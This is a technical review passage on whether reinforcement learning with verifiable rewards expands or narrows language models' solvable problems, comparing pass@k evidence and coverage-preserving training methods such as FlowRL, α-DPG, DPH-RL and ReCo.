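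*MATH-Beyond* (2025) builds this dependence into a benchmark. It contains only questions that the base model fails to solve in a set number of attempts, and any success after training counts as expansion. Some of those successes will be luck, because the base model would solve some of the questions in a second set of attempts.

### ProRL and larger sampling budgets

The best-known claim that training expands what a model can solve comes from ProRL, the 2025 project behind the small models in several earlier comparisons. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's developers blamed earlier negative results on runs that stopped after a few hundred steps, and reported that much longer training reached new kinds of solutions. Their recipe also periodically resets the reference model and the optimiser's running averages of past gradients.

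Part of this evidence disappeared when the base model was allowed more attempts per question. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the base model caught up with ProRL on graph colouring but not on arc_1d. Outside the puzzles, more questions were solved only by the base model than only by ProRL.

Many gains from other training runs also shrink or disappear when models get more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K questions that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model answered them correctly 23.5 percent of the time and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for factual questions. Trained models had a large lead at up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts rose towards 256. The paper concludes that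 training mainly makes improbable answers easier to sample, rather than adding new facts.

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 questions within 64 attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The developers cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, but they had not tried ProRL's recipe.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent as OLMo-2-1B trained. They treat the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That reasonably explains the initial 94.5 percent, but not the 2.4-point increase.

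### Following the unsolved questions

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through the MATH training set, and tracks gains question by question. Training uses eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty. The base model failed in all 256 samples on each of 265 questions from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The table shows how many of these the model solved during training, again with 256 samples each.

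| Correct responses out of 256 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 20 | At any of six checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 | 134 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 | 64 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

By epoch 20, the model could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 questions that the base model solved, so it solved 114 fewer overall. Losses and gains were closer in *Flat-RLVR* (2026), where GRPO lost 6.3 percent of problems and newly solved 5.4 percent.

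Many of the 70 early gains rest on a single correct response. A second set of samples from the base model would also have included correct answers to some of the 265 questions, but the study does not report that comparison. The 11 questions with at least five successes are better evidence, although testing six checkpoints raised the odds of a lucky result. Real gains may therefore cover only a few percent of the unsolved questions.

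The study explains the losses as overtraining. If s is the success probability on a question, a small increase in s raises pass@k at a rate of

k(1 − s)^(k − 1)

For k = 256, this rate is 256 when s is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when s is 1/8. One success in eight rollouts suggests that s is about 1/8, so further training on that question can barely raise its pass@256. Training can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most often.

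The share of training questions with seven or eight successes grew from 16.0 to 64.3 percent during the run. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

However, this argument considers only how training on a question affects that same question. The 265 unsolved questions were outside the training set, so every genuine gain on them came from training on other questions, through shared parameters. Updates on questions the model could already solve may have contributed.

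### Training only on the hardest questions

To test the overtraining account, the researchers ran versions of training that each computed the gradient only from questions with a set number of successes (0, 1, 4 or 8) in the current eight rollouts. Training on questions with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on questions with more successes could lower pass@256, and the drop tended to grow with the number of successes.

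Ordinary GRPO gets no signal when all eight responses fail, so this experiment gave each wrong response a reward of −1. The update then made all eight responses less likely. A question left the group whenever one of its rollouts succeeded, so the run never directly reinforced a correct response. Correct solutions could become more likely only as a side effect of penalising wrong ones.

Questions with no successes produced only penalties and those with eight produced only reinforcement, so the experiment changed both the difficulty of the questions and the kind of update. Zhu and colleagues' wrong-only training used questions of every difficulty and also preserved coverage. Applying penalties alone to the questions with one or four successes would help separate the two effects.

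The group with no successes also included many questions the model could already solve. If a model has a 90 percent chance of solving a question within 256 attempts, all eight rollouts still fail 93 percent of the time. Some of the improvement in pass@256 may therefore come from making the base model's rare solutions more likely.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* also separated questions by difficulty, but used ordinary GRPO. It removed MATH questions that the model could not solve even after training, divided the rest into groups by accuracy, and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on different groups. The table shows pass@128 in percent.

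| Training questions | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

Of the trained models, the one trained on hard questions scored highest on every benchmark, but its largest gain over the base model was 1.1 points. When the researchers extended this training to 2,048 steps, pass@128 kept rising on the questions that the base model had never solved, but it fell overall because the model was forgetting easier questions. Training on all the questions did not produce the same rise on unsolved questions, so repeated sampling alone is unlikely to explain it.

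The researchers attribute this trade-off to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. To demonstrate the effect, they pretrained a small handwritten-digit classifier on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then applied GRPO with a reward for the right label. Coverage shrank when GRPO started from the pretrained network, but not when it started from random weights. Training on the rare digits initially raised pass@k, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones.

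For language models, the evidence is less direct. If θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after training, a linear approximation to the trained model's token scores is

z(θ) ≈ z(θ₀) + ∇z(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The KL divergence between the trained model and this approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four public models trained with reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two supervised models. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to adjust how a model uses its existing features without changing them much. The comparison does not show that this is why hard questions are difficult to learn.

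*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that choosing training questions based on the model's current limits can raise pass@256 above the base model's. The paper counts a problem as newly reachable if the model solves it within 256 attempts.

### Earlier checkpoints and a trillion parameters

Expansion may be easier when reinforcement learning starts from a less developed model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to intermediate checkpoints. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent and also raised pass@32.

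In one comparison, applying GRPO directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Supervised fine-tuning of the same checkpoint also raised pass@32, but GRPO then lowered pass@32 slightly while still improving pass@1. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the supervised stage, rather than reinforcement learning itself, restricts exploration.

A test with 32 attempts cannot support that conclusion. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models overtook their GRPO-trained versions only after tens or hundreds of attempts, even though those versions had no separate supervised stage. Bansal and colleagues also left out runs from the earliest checkpoints that failed to improve, so their results show what early training can do but not how reliably it works.

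Direct GRPO was less effective on the harder MATH questions. A 4-billion-parameter model started with higher accuracy but gained no more from GRPO than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from GRPO. The abilities GRPO can develop therefore seem to depend heavily on relevant pretraining.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with one trillion parameters, far larger than the models in the earlier comparisons. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening.

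Discovery here means that training unlocked abilities that were dormant after pretraining, so the "new" answers were already possible but improbable. Part of the early rise could come from learning to answer in the required format and to reason step by step, which the pretrained model rarely did. The curve can also stay level while the set of solved questions changes, if the model gains and loses equal numbers of them. Tang and colleagues describe pretrained knowledge as a rigid upper bound on what reinforcement learning can reach, but a plateau under one training recipe does not establish such a bound.

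### Does narrowing come first or last?

Yao and colleagues predict a different order, with narrowing first and expansion later. In their analysis of a single choice between tokens, the expected change in the score of token v is proportional to

(probability of v) × (reward of v − average reward)

As in Huang and colleagues' example of coverage collapse, a common token with a good reward gains probability first. A rare token with a better reward catches up only after the wrong tokens have almost disappeared.

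This recovery requires unequal rewards. If both tokens always led to a correct answer, each would earn 1 under a 0/1 reward, and neither would have an advantage once the wrong tokens were gone. Even with unequal rewards, the theorem from Huang and colleagues shows that recovery can take impractically long.

Yao and colleagues track entropy during training but report pass@k only for the finished models, so their experiments do not test whether coverage first falls and then recovers. The table compares their prediction with the other results.

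| Source | What counts as expansion | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* | A success after the base model failed 256 times | Mostly early; losses later exceed gains |
| Tang and colleagues | A rise in pass@1024 | Early, then levels off |
| *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* | A success on a question the base model never solved when sampled | Continues during long training on hard questions |
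| Bansal and colleagues | A rise in pass@32 | By the end of training, if GRPO starts directly from the checkpoint |
| Yao and colleagues | An improbable correct choice rises above a probability of 1/k | Late, in theory |

The choice of training questions may explain some of the disagreement. As a model improves on a fixed mixture of questions, more of its updates come from questions it can already solve. Training only on hard questions delays this, which could allow gains to continue.

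Long training is not enough by itself. In the runs that Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested at several points in training, coverage fell late in training. Coverage could still recover late under a recipe like ProRL's, with resets and a broad range of tasks, but none of the studies in the table tested this.

### Combining known skills

Training can also produce a new solution by combining skills that the model already has. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* represents a solution as a sequence of choices between existing skills, with a reward only for the final answer. The direction of learning at each step depends on the task-advantage ratio:

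P(success if the model chooses this skill) / P(success if it chooses another)

On average, training makes a skill more likely when its ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. If each correct choice doubles the chance of success, the ratio for correct choices is 2 at every step, and the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the solution's length rather than exponentially.

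Other combinations give almost no signal until every step is right. In a parity task, the model must find the product of an unknown subset of d numbers, each 1 or −1. It decides for each number whether to include it. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time. If the base model chooses at random, the advantage ratio for a correct choice exceeds 1 by only 1/2^(d − 1), or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 numbers.

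The ratio also depends on how often the base model already makes the right choices. In the paper's simplest example, there are two equally common types of question, and the model makes two choices between A and B. AA is correct for both types, while BB is correct only for the first. The model chooses A with probability p each time, whatever the question. If its first choice is A, it succeeds with probability p. If its first choice is B, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for A is therefore

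2p / (1 − p)

This is above 1 only if p is greater than 1/3. Two models on either side of that threshold can start with almost the same accuracy and end up very differently:

| Starting probability of A | Accuracy before training | Success on second type before training | Accuracy after training | Success on second type after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33.5% | 9% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 34% | 16% | 100% | 100% |

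In the first row, training raises average accuracy but leaves the model unable to solve half the questions, because it strengthens a shortcut that works only for the other half. In the second row, the model learns the combination that solves every question through the same kind of update. The values after training are limits with very large batches, and the theory assumes the model already has both skills.

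Having the separate skills may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), researchers pretrained models on two operations separately but never on tasks that combined them. The base model scored zero on the combined task, and GRPO did not raise the score. When pretraining included a modest share of combined tasks, GRPO did help. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether training can add an ability the base model lacks, because the researchers controlled the pretraining data.

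Once a model can combine some steps, training can extend that ability. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and found that the models generalised to problems with more numbers and to expression structures absent from training. The models learned balanced calculations before deeply nested ones and remained unreliable on some nested structures. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found larger improvements on combinations close to the training length.

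*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics questions, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three questions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.4 percent accuracy, compared with 40.3 percent after training on the original questions. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 percent. These are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models combined steps more reliably, but not how many chains became solvable for the first time.

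In an experiment on search agents by Zhai and colleagues, training lowered success on bridge questions from 36.3 to 33.5 percent with one attempt but raised it from 77 to 81 percent with 64 attempts. In mathematics, training usually has the opposite effect. Testing with 64 attempts cannot establish the paper's claim that the additional questions are beyond the base agent "at any sampling budget".

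## Which changes to training keep more solutions?

Several modified versions of RLVR solve more questions than GRPO when each model gets many attempts. Fewer solve more than the base model, mostly by small margins. These methods change the target distribution, the divergence that measures distance from it, or the weight of each response, so their results also help test the explanations of shrinkage.

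### Changing the target

*FlowRL* starts from a target that depends only on the reward and then adds the base model, so the final target is the exponential tilt. Its trajectory-balance loss for a response y to a question x is

( log Z(x) + log π(y | x) − log q(y | x) − R(x, y)/λ )²

where π is the model in training, q is the base model and Z(x) is the constant that makes the target's probabilities sum to one. If π equals the tilt, the loss is zero for every response. Training repeats four operations:

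1. Sample eight responses to each question, check them and rescale their rewards within the group, as GRPO does.
2. Estimate log Z(x) with a small separate network that reads the question.
3. Divide each response's log-probabilities by its length, so that long responses do not dominate the loss.
4. Reduce the squared loss, with a clipped correction for how far the model has moved since it wrote the responses.

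FlowRL still minimises reverse KL, because it can average only over responses from the model being trained. Without the length adjustment, the average gradient is proportional to that of KL(π ‖ tilt). By Dymetman's identity, this is also the gradient of expected reward with a KL penalty of weight λ, so FlowRL differs less from ordinary penalised training than it first appears.

The length adjustment also makes the penalty much weaker. *GFlowRL*, whose loss has the same adjustment, shows that if every response has L tokens, the penalty's effective weight is λ/L. FlowRL sets λ to 1/15, so for 1,000-token responses the effective weight is about 0.00007, less than a tenth of the weight in the DeepSeek run.

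When solutions differ in length, the length adjustment changes the target. Suppose the base model has two correct solutions to a question, one of 500 tokens and one of 1,000, each with a probability of 0.5 percent. The tilt would keep them equally likely. With the length adjustment and a small λ, the exact optimum gives the short one 7 percent and the long one 93 percent. For lengths of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, the split is 39 to 61. Both solutions still gain probability, so a model that reached this target would not lose coverage.

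GFlowRL removes the network that estimates log Z(x). In its place it uses the group average of

R/λ + log q(y | x) − log π(y | x)

On average, this estimate is lower than the true log Z(x) by exactly the remaining reverse KL divergence, so the two are equal only when the model matches the target. GFlowRL also clips unusually large errors. Removing this clipping lowered its average mathematics accuracy from 40.9 to 37.0 percent.

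GFlowRL reports that FlowRL's network for estimating log Z(x) contributed almost nothing, and removes it. When random noise replaced the network's output, FlowRL's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.2 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for the original. Part of the explanation is that any term that is the same for every response cancels out of the average gradient, provided the responses come from the current model and there is no length adjustment. A poor estimate of log Z(x) therefore makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction. In one public FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded one million at 55 of 421 steps.

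FlowRL and GFlowRL both reached higher accuracy than GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the six-benchmark average was 23.0 percent before training, 32.5 percent with GRPO, 35.6 percent with FlowRL and 40.9 percent with GFlowRL. A language model also rated the variety of solutions to AIME problems on a scale from 1 to 5, and GRPO scored 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. These ratings include wrong solutions, so they do not measure coverage.

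The available coverage figures are pass@16 scores on LiveCodeBench, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the starting model. The base model scored 49.5 percent, GRPO 52.3 percent, FlowRL 56.3 percent and GFlowRL 58.1 percent. FlowRL's tests cut off every response at 8,192 tokens, the same limit as in training. This may have put the base model at a disadvantage, since the responses of ProRL's smaller distilled base model were longer than that on average.

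DMPO, the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, uses a target that leaves out the base model. It considers only the G responses sampled for one question and gives response i the target share

t_i = exp(R_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(R_j/τ)

where τ is 1/15. The model's own share is

m_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

where ℓ_i is the response's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the average of (t_i − m_i)² to the GRPO loss, with a weight of 2. With 0/1 rewards, every sampled success has the same target share, however rare it was under the base model. A correct solution outside the group has no share at all.

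The paper presents this loss as an approximation to forward KL, but the two can favour different responses when the shares are far apart. For example, suppose a group of eight responses has two successes, with average log-probabilities of −0.1 and −0.5, and six failures, each at −0.3. Forward KL pushes the two successes up by 0.35 and 0.40, so the less likely one gains more. The squared error pushes them up in proportion to 0.053 and 0.041, which favours the more likely one, so the matching term does little here to protect the rarer solution.

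The DMPO researchers tested their method on ten kinds of graph problem, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. A problem can have many valid solutions of different quality, and the reward depends on how close a solution's quality comes to that of a conventional algorithm's solution. Models trained on these problems from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct reached 38.4 percent of the reference quality with GRPO, 38.5 percent with DMPO's matching term alone, and 43.1 percent with full DMPO.

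DMPO ended with lower entropy than GRPO and a higher training reward, 0.85 compared with 0.75. The GRPO model's responses shrank from about 600 tokens to fewer than 200, while the DMPO model's stayed near 400. The researchers interpret the low entropy as confident execution of varied strategies. Even if they are wrong, the result is another reason not to use entropy as a measure of coverage, because the GRPO model had higher entropy and found worse solutions.

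With 16 attempts, the best solutions from DMPO reached 58.3 percent of the reference quality, compared with 51.9 percent for GRPO. The share of problems with at least one valid solution was almost the same, at 97.9 percent for DMPO and 96.0 percent for GRPO. This comparison did not include the base model, so it cannot show whether DMPO preserved what the base model could do.

### Changing the divergence

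In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) keep the target fixed and change how training measures distance from it. The target is the filtered model, the base model conditioned on correctness. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1.

1. Sample four responses to each question and check them.
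2. Estimate the base model's success probability from the same responses, correcting for the fact that the current model wrote them.
3. Calculate the target probability p(y) of each response, which is zero if the response is wrong.
4. Replace the usual reward with min( (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, 10 ), and apply an ordinary policy-gradient update with the average reward of the other responses subtracted.

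The table shows how the new reward depends on α.

| Response | Reward at α = 0.25 | Reward at α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a tenth of its target probability | 4.62 | 0.002 |
| Correct, at its target probability | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, with twice its target probability | −0.41 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, all correct responses get nearly the same reward, so the update is almost the same as plain reward maximisation. At α = 0.25, a correct solution that the model samples too rarely gets a much larger reward than one it samples too often. The model must still sample the rare solution before training can reinforce it, but a large reward can make up for rare sampling. The cap of 10 limits this protection, because at α = 0.25 the reward stops growing once a solution's probability falls below about 1/24 of its target.

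Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, where a program checks every step of a proof. This prevents lucky final answers and faulty reasoning from inflating the base model's score. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Problems solved |
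|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3 | 86.5 | 173 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 162 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 174 |
| GRPO with *Rewarding the Unlikely* | 67.7 | 86.0 | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 176 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 177 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 163 |
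| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 163 |

The model trained with GRPO solved 11 fewer problems than the base model, which is good evidence that shrinkage also occurs when the checker verifies the whole solution. Its proofs were also less varied. The entropy of its tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof, was 1.64, compared with 2.81 for the base model, and it wrote the same proof 16 times for one problem.

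Moving from forward to reverse KL raised accuracy and lowered coverage. At α = 0.25, the trained model solved four more problems than the base model. It lost only three that the base model had solved, so it must have gained seven. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the result is better evidence that training preserved support than that it expanded it.

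Some of the intermediate results also look noisy. At α = 0.96, the model almost matched GRPO's accuracy and solved ten more problems, but most of that advantage was gone at α = 0.97, a sudden change that the theory does not predict.

GRPO with a strong reverse-KL penalty (0.1) solved as many problems as the base model, which complicates the case against reverse KL. Its accuracy was only 1.3 points below that of α-DPG at α = 0.25. The method from *Rewarding the Unlikely*, which gives more credit to improbable successes, reached almost the same accuracy and coverage as α-DPG at α = 0.9. Changing the divergence is therefore one way to trade accuracy against coverage, but other changes to training give similar results.

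Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the choice of divergence. They also point out that a divergence can change which distribution is best when the model cannot represent the target, or change the path that training takes. They suggest raising α gradually during a run. If this kept more diversity than training at a high α throughout, it would show that the path affects diversity.

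### Rehearsing the base model's answers

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues protect coverage by making the model practise responses from the base model. Their method is called DPH-RL:

1. Before training, sample eight responses per question from the base model. Put questions that it nearly always solves in one set and the rest in another.
2. For each question in the nearly solved set, draw one more response. Keep it if it is correct, and otherwise discard the question or move it to the other set.
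3. Train on the harder set with the usual clipped reward-maximising loss and no KL penalty.
4. On the nearly solved set, replace the reward with a divergence from the base model, calculated on the stored responses.

With forward KL, the last step amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the base model's correct responses, because the base model's term in the formula stays constant during training. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically.

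Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for Bird, a benchmark of questions about databases. They also tested it on Spider, a similar benchmark with different databases, and on six mathematics benchmarks unrelated to the training. In the table, "one answer" means greedy decoding, and the mathematics column shows the average of scores with 8 to 64 attempts.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
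|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird itself, the reverse-KL run and the forward-KL version of DPH-RL scored nearly the same, both with one answer and with 16. On the other tests their scores differed widely, and in mathematics the reverse-KL run did worse than even GRPO without a penalty.

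However, the comparison changes more than the direction of the KL divergence. DPH-RL also takes its responses from the base model, applies the divergence only to selected questions, and stops rewarding the model on those questions. Any of these changes could have helped. Running forward and reverse KL separately on the same questions would isolate the effect of direction.

The mathematics result fits the idea that questions interfere with one another through shared parameters. The stored responses were all database queries, yet rehearsing them preserved mathematical ability, so the rehearsal must have limited changes to parameters that both kinds of task use.

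Even a small amount of rehearsal helped. Li and colleagues rehearsed only the 692 of 8,958 training questions that the base model had solved in all eight attempts. Pass@16 on Bird was 73.5 percent, which recovers about four fifths of the drop under GRPO, and accuracy with one answer was 61.4 percent. They recommend this setting.

At the other extreme, they trained on every question with both the reward and the rehearsal loss. Pass@16 rose to 76.6 percent, slightly above the base model, but accuracy with one answer again fell, to 57.4 percent, which is below GRPO's.

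Results from mathematics training depended on the starting model. For Llama, the average over seven benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts was 55.1 percent before training, 51.8 percent after GRPO and about 54 percent after either version of DPH-RL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average was 65.4 percent before training, 67.7 percent after GRPO and 70.7 percent after the Jensen–Shannon version of DPH-RL. On the two AIME sets, where GRPO reduced this model's coverage, the Jensen–Shannon version solved one more question than the base model in 2024 and one fewer in 2025.

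### Changing the weights

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, keep the reward and change how much each response and token contributes to the update. They argue that GRPO favours responses that are already common because those responses appear more often in its groups. ReCo makes two changes:

1. Multiply each response's contribution by 1/(G × p̄), where G is the group size and p̄ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities.
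2. Replace the usual ratio of new to old token probability, p/p_old, with p(1 − p) / [p_old(1 − p_old)].

The second change makes updates smaller for tokens that are already close to certain. If a token's probability has risen from 0.8 to 0.9 since sampling, the usual ratio is 1.125, while ReCo's is 0.56. If it has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the usual ratio is 1.5 and ReCo's is 1.31. Both ratios equal 1 in the first update on a fresh batch, so this change affects only later updates on that batch.

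The first change gives rarer responses only slightly more weight. Two long responses can differ in probability by a factor of many billions, but their average token probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.61, so the rarer response gets only about 1.5 times the weight of the other.

The formula also shrinks the whole reward term several-fold but leaves the KL penalty as it is in the GRPO baseline. With groups of eight and average token probabilities between 0.6 and 1, the penalty becomes about five to eight times as strong relative to the reward. Park and colleagues report that ReCo's training reward rose more slowly than GRPO's and that its responses stayed more varied. A stronger penalty could produce both effects. In the F-GRPO experiments, a lower learning rate alone recovered much of the lost coverage, so a comparison needs to control for the size of the updates.

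Park and colleagues trained three models on the MATH dataset and tested them on five benchmarks. The table shows average pass@64.

| Model | Base | GRPO | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 46.2 | 57.5 |

ReCo beat GRPO on every benchmark with every model, and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it performed about as well as GRPO when given few attempts. Llama was the harder test because GRPO had lost 13.5 points there. ReCo recovered most of that loss but stayed below the base model on average.

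Another option is to give more weight to hard questions by maximising the logarithm of the success probability s instead of s itself. This is maximum likelihood with "the answer is correct" as the observed event. The logarithm can be written as

log s = −[ (1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 + (1 − s)³/3 + … ]

Since (1 − s)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, this objective rewards improvements in pass@k at every k.

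In the earlier two-question example, the change nearly tripled average reward but lowered the sum of the logarithms of the two success probabilities from −5.8 to −9.3. It is therefore a large improvement under ordinary reward maximisation but a large deterioration under maximum likelihood, and an optimiser that followed the maximum-likelihood objective exactly would not make it.

Averaging over only the successful rollouts in each group gives an estimate of the gradient. The table shows how strongly different updates push up a question's success probability on average with 16 rollouts, relative to plain reward maximisation.

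| Success probability | Plain reward | GRPO | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.7 | 14.9 |

With unlimited samples, the last figure would be 100. It is much lower because most groups of samples contain no success. Maximum likelihood also multiplies the updates for all solutions to a question by the same factor, so the balance between those solutions stays as it was under plain reward maximisation. It should therefore help more with questions the model has stopped solving than with methods it has stopped using.

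Reweighting cannot help when every rollout on a question fails. *SAGE* uses guided exploration to try to find solutions that ordinary sampling misses. Evolution strategies make several copies of the model, add random noise to each copy's weights, score each copy on a set of questions, and move the original weights towards the copies with the best scores. If the score is average reward, a copy that uses one method ranks equal to an equally accurate copy that uses ten. Any advantage in coverage would then have to come from how the search changes the weights.

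### Does distribution matching preserve coverage?

The table brings together the measured results. Each cell gives the scores of the base model, GRPO and the modified method in that order.

| Method | Starting model and test | Pass@1 | Largest k | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 / 32.8 / 37.4 | 16 | 49.5 / 52.3 / 56.3 |
| GFlowRL | Same | 30.7 / 32.8 / 38.6 | 16 | 49.5 / 52.3 / 58.1 |
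| DMPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, graph problems (valid solutions) | – / 54.7 / 57.7 | 16 | – / 96.0 / 97.9 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, Lean | 55.3 / 70.0 / 62.0 | 256 | 86.5 / 81.0 / 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | Same | 55.3 / 70.0 / 71.7 | 256 | 86.5 / 81.0 / 81.5 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bird | 42.4 / 58.5 / 62.8 (greedy) | 16 | 75.0 / 67.7 / 72.4 |
| DPH-RL, all questions rehearsed | Same | 42.4 / 58.5 / 57.4 (greedy) | 16 | 75.0 / 67.7 / 76.6 |
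| ReCo | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five mathematics benchmarks | – | 64 | 59.7 / 46.2 / 57.5 |

Li and colleagues also plotted results on Bird for up to 256 attempts. GRPO levelled off at around 75 percent, and the DPH-RL models stayed well above it.

Tests have not shown that FlowRL or GFlowRL reduces coverage, but they were unlikely to detect a loss. With 16 attempts, GRPO also scored above the base model on LiveCodeBench, and in mathematics the base model often needed more than 16 attempts to overtake the trained model. Testing both FlowRL and the base model with 256 or more attempts would be far more informative.

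FlowRL's advantage in accuracy is uncertain too. When the DMPO researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with FlowRL and with GRPO, FlowRL averaged 40.2 percent on six mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 42.5 percent. FlowRL scored higher than GRPO in the FlowRL paper's experiments, but those used different starting models and training questions, so the ranking may depend on the setup.

The Lean experiment is the most direct evidence because every α-DPG run had the same target. The trained model solved slightly more problems than the base model when the divergence was near forward KL, and ten fewer when it was near reverse KL. Distribution matching can therefore preserve or reduce coverage, even when the target contains every correct solution.

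This result gives only limited support to the claim that distribution matching itself has a narrowing effect. The run that lost the most coverage used an update almost identical to reward maximisation. The runs that kept coverage also gained less accuracy, so part of their advantage may come from staying closer to the base model. Comparing the methods at equal pass@1, with several training runs each, would separate these possibilities.
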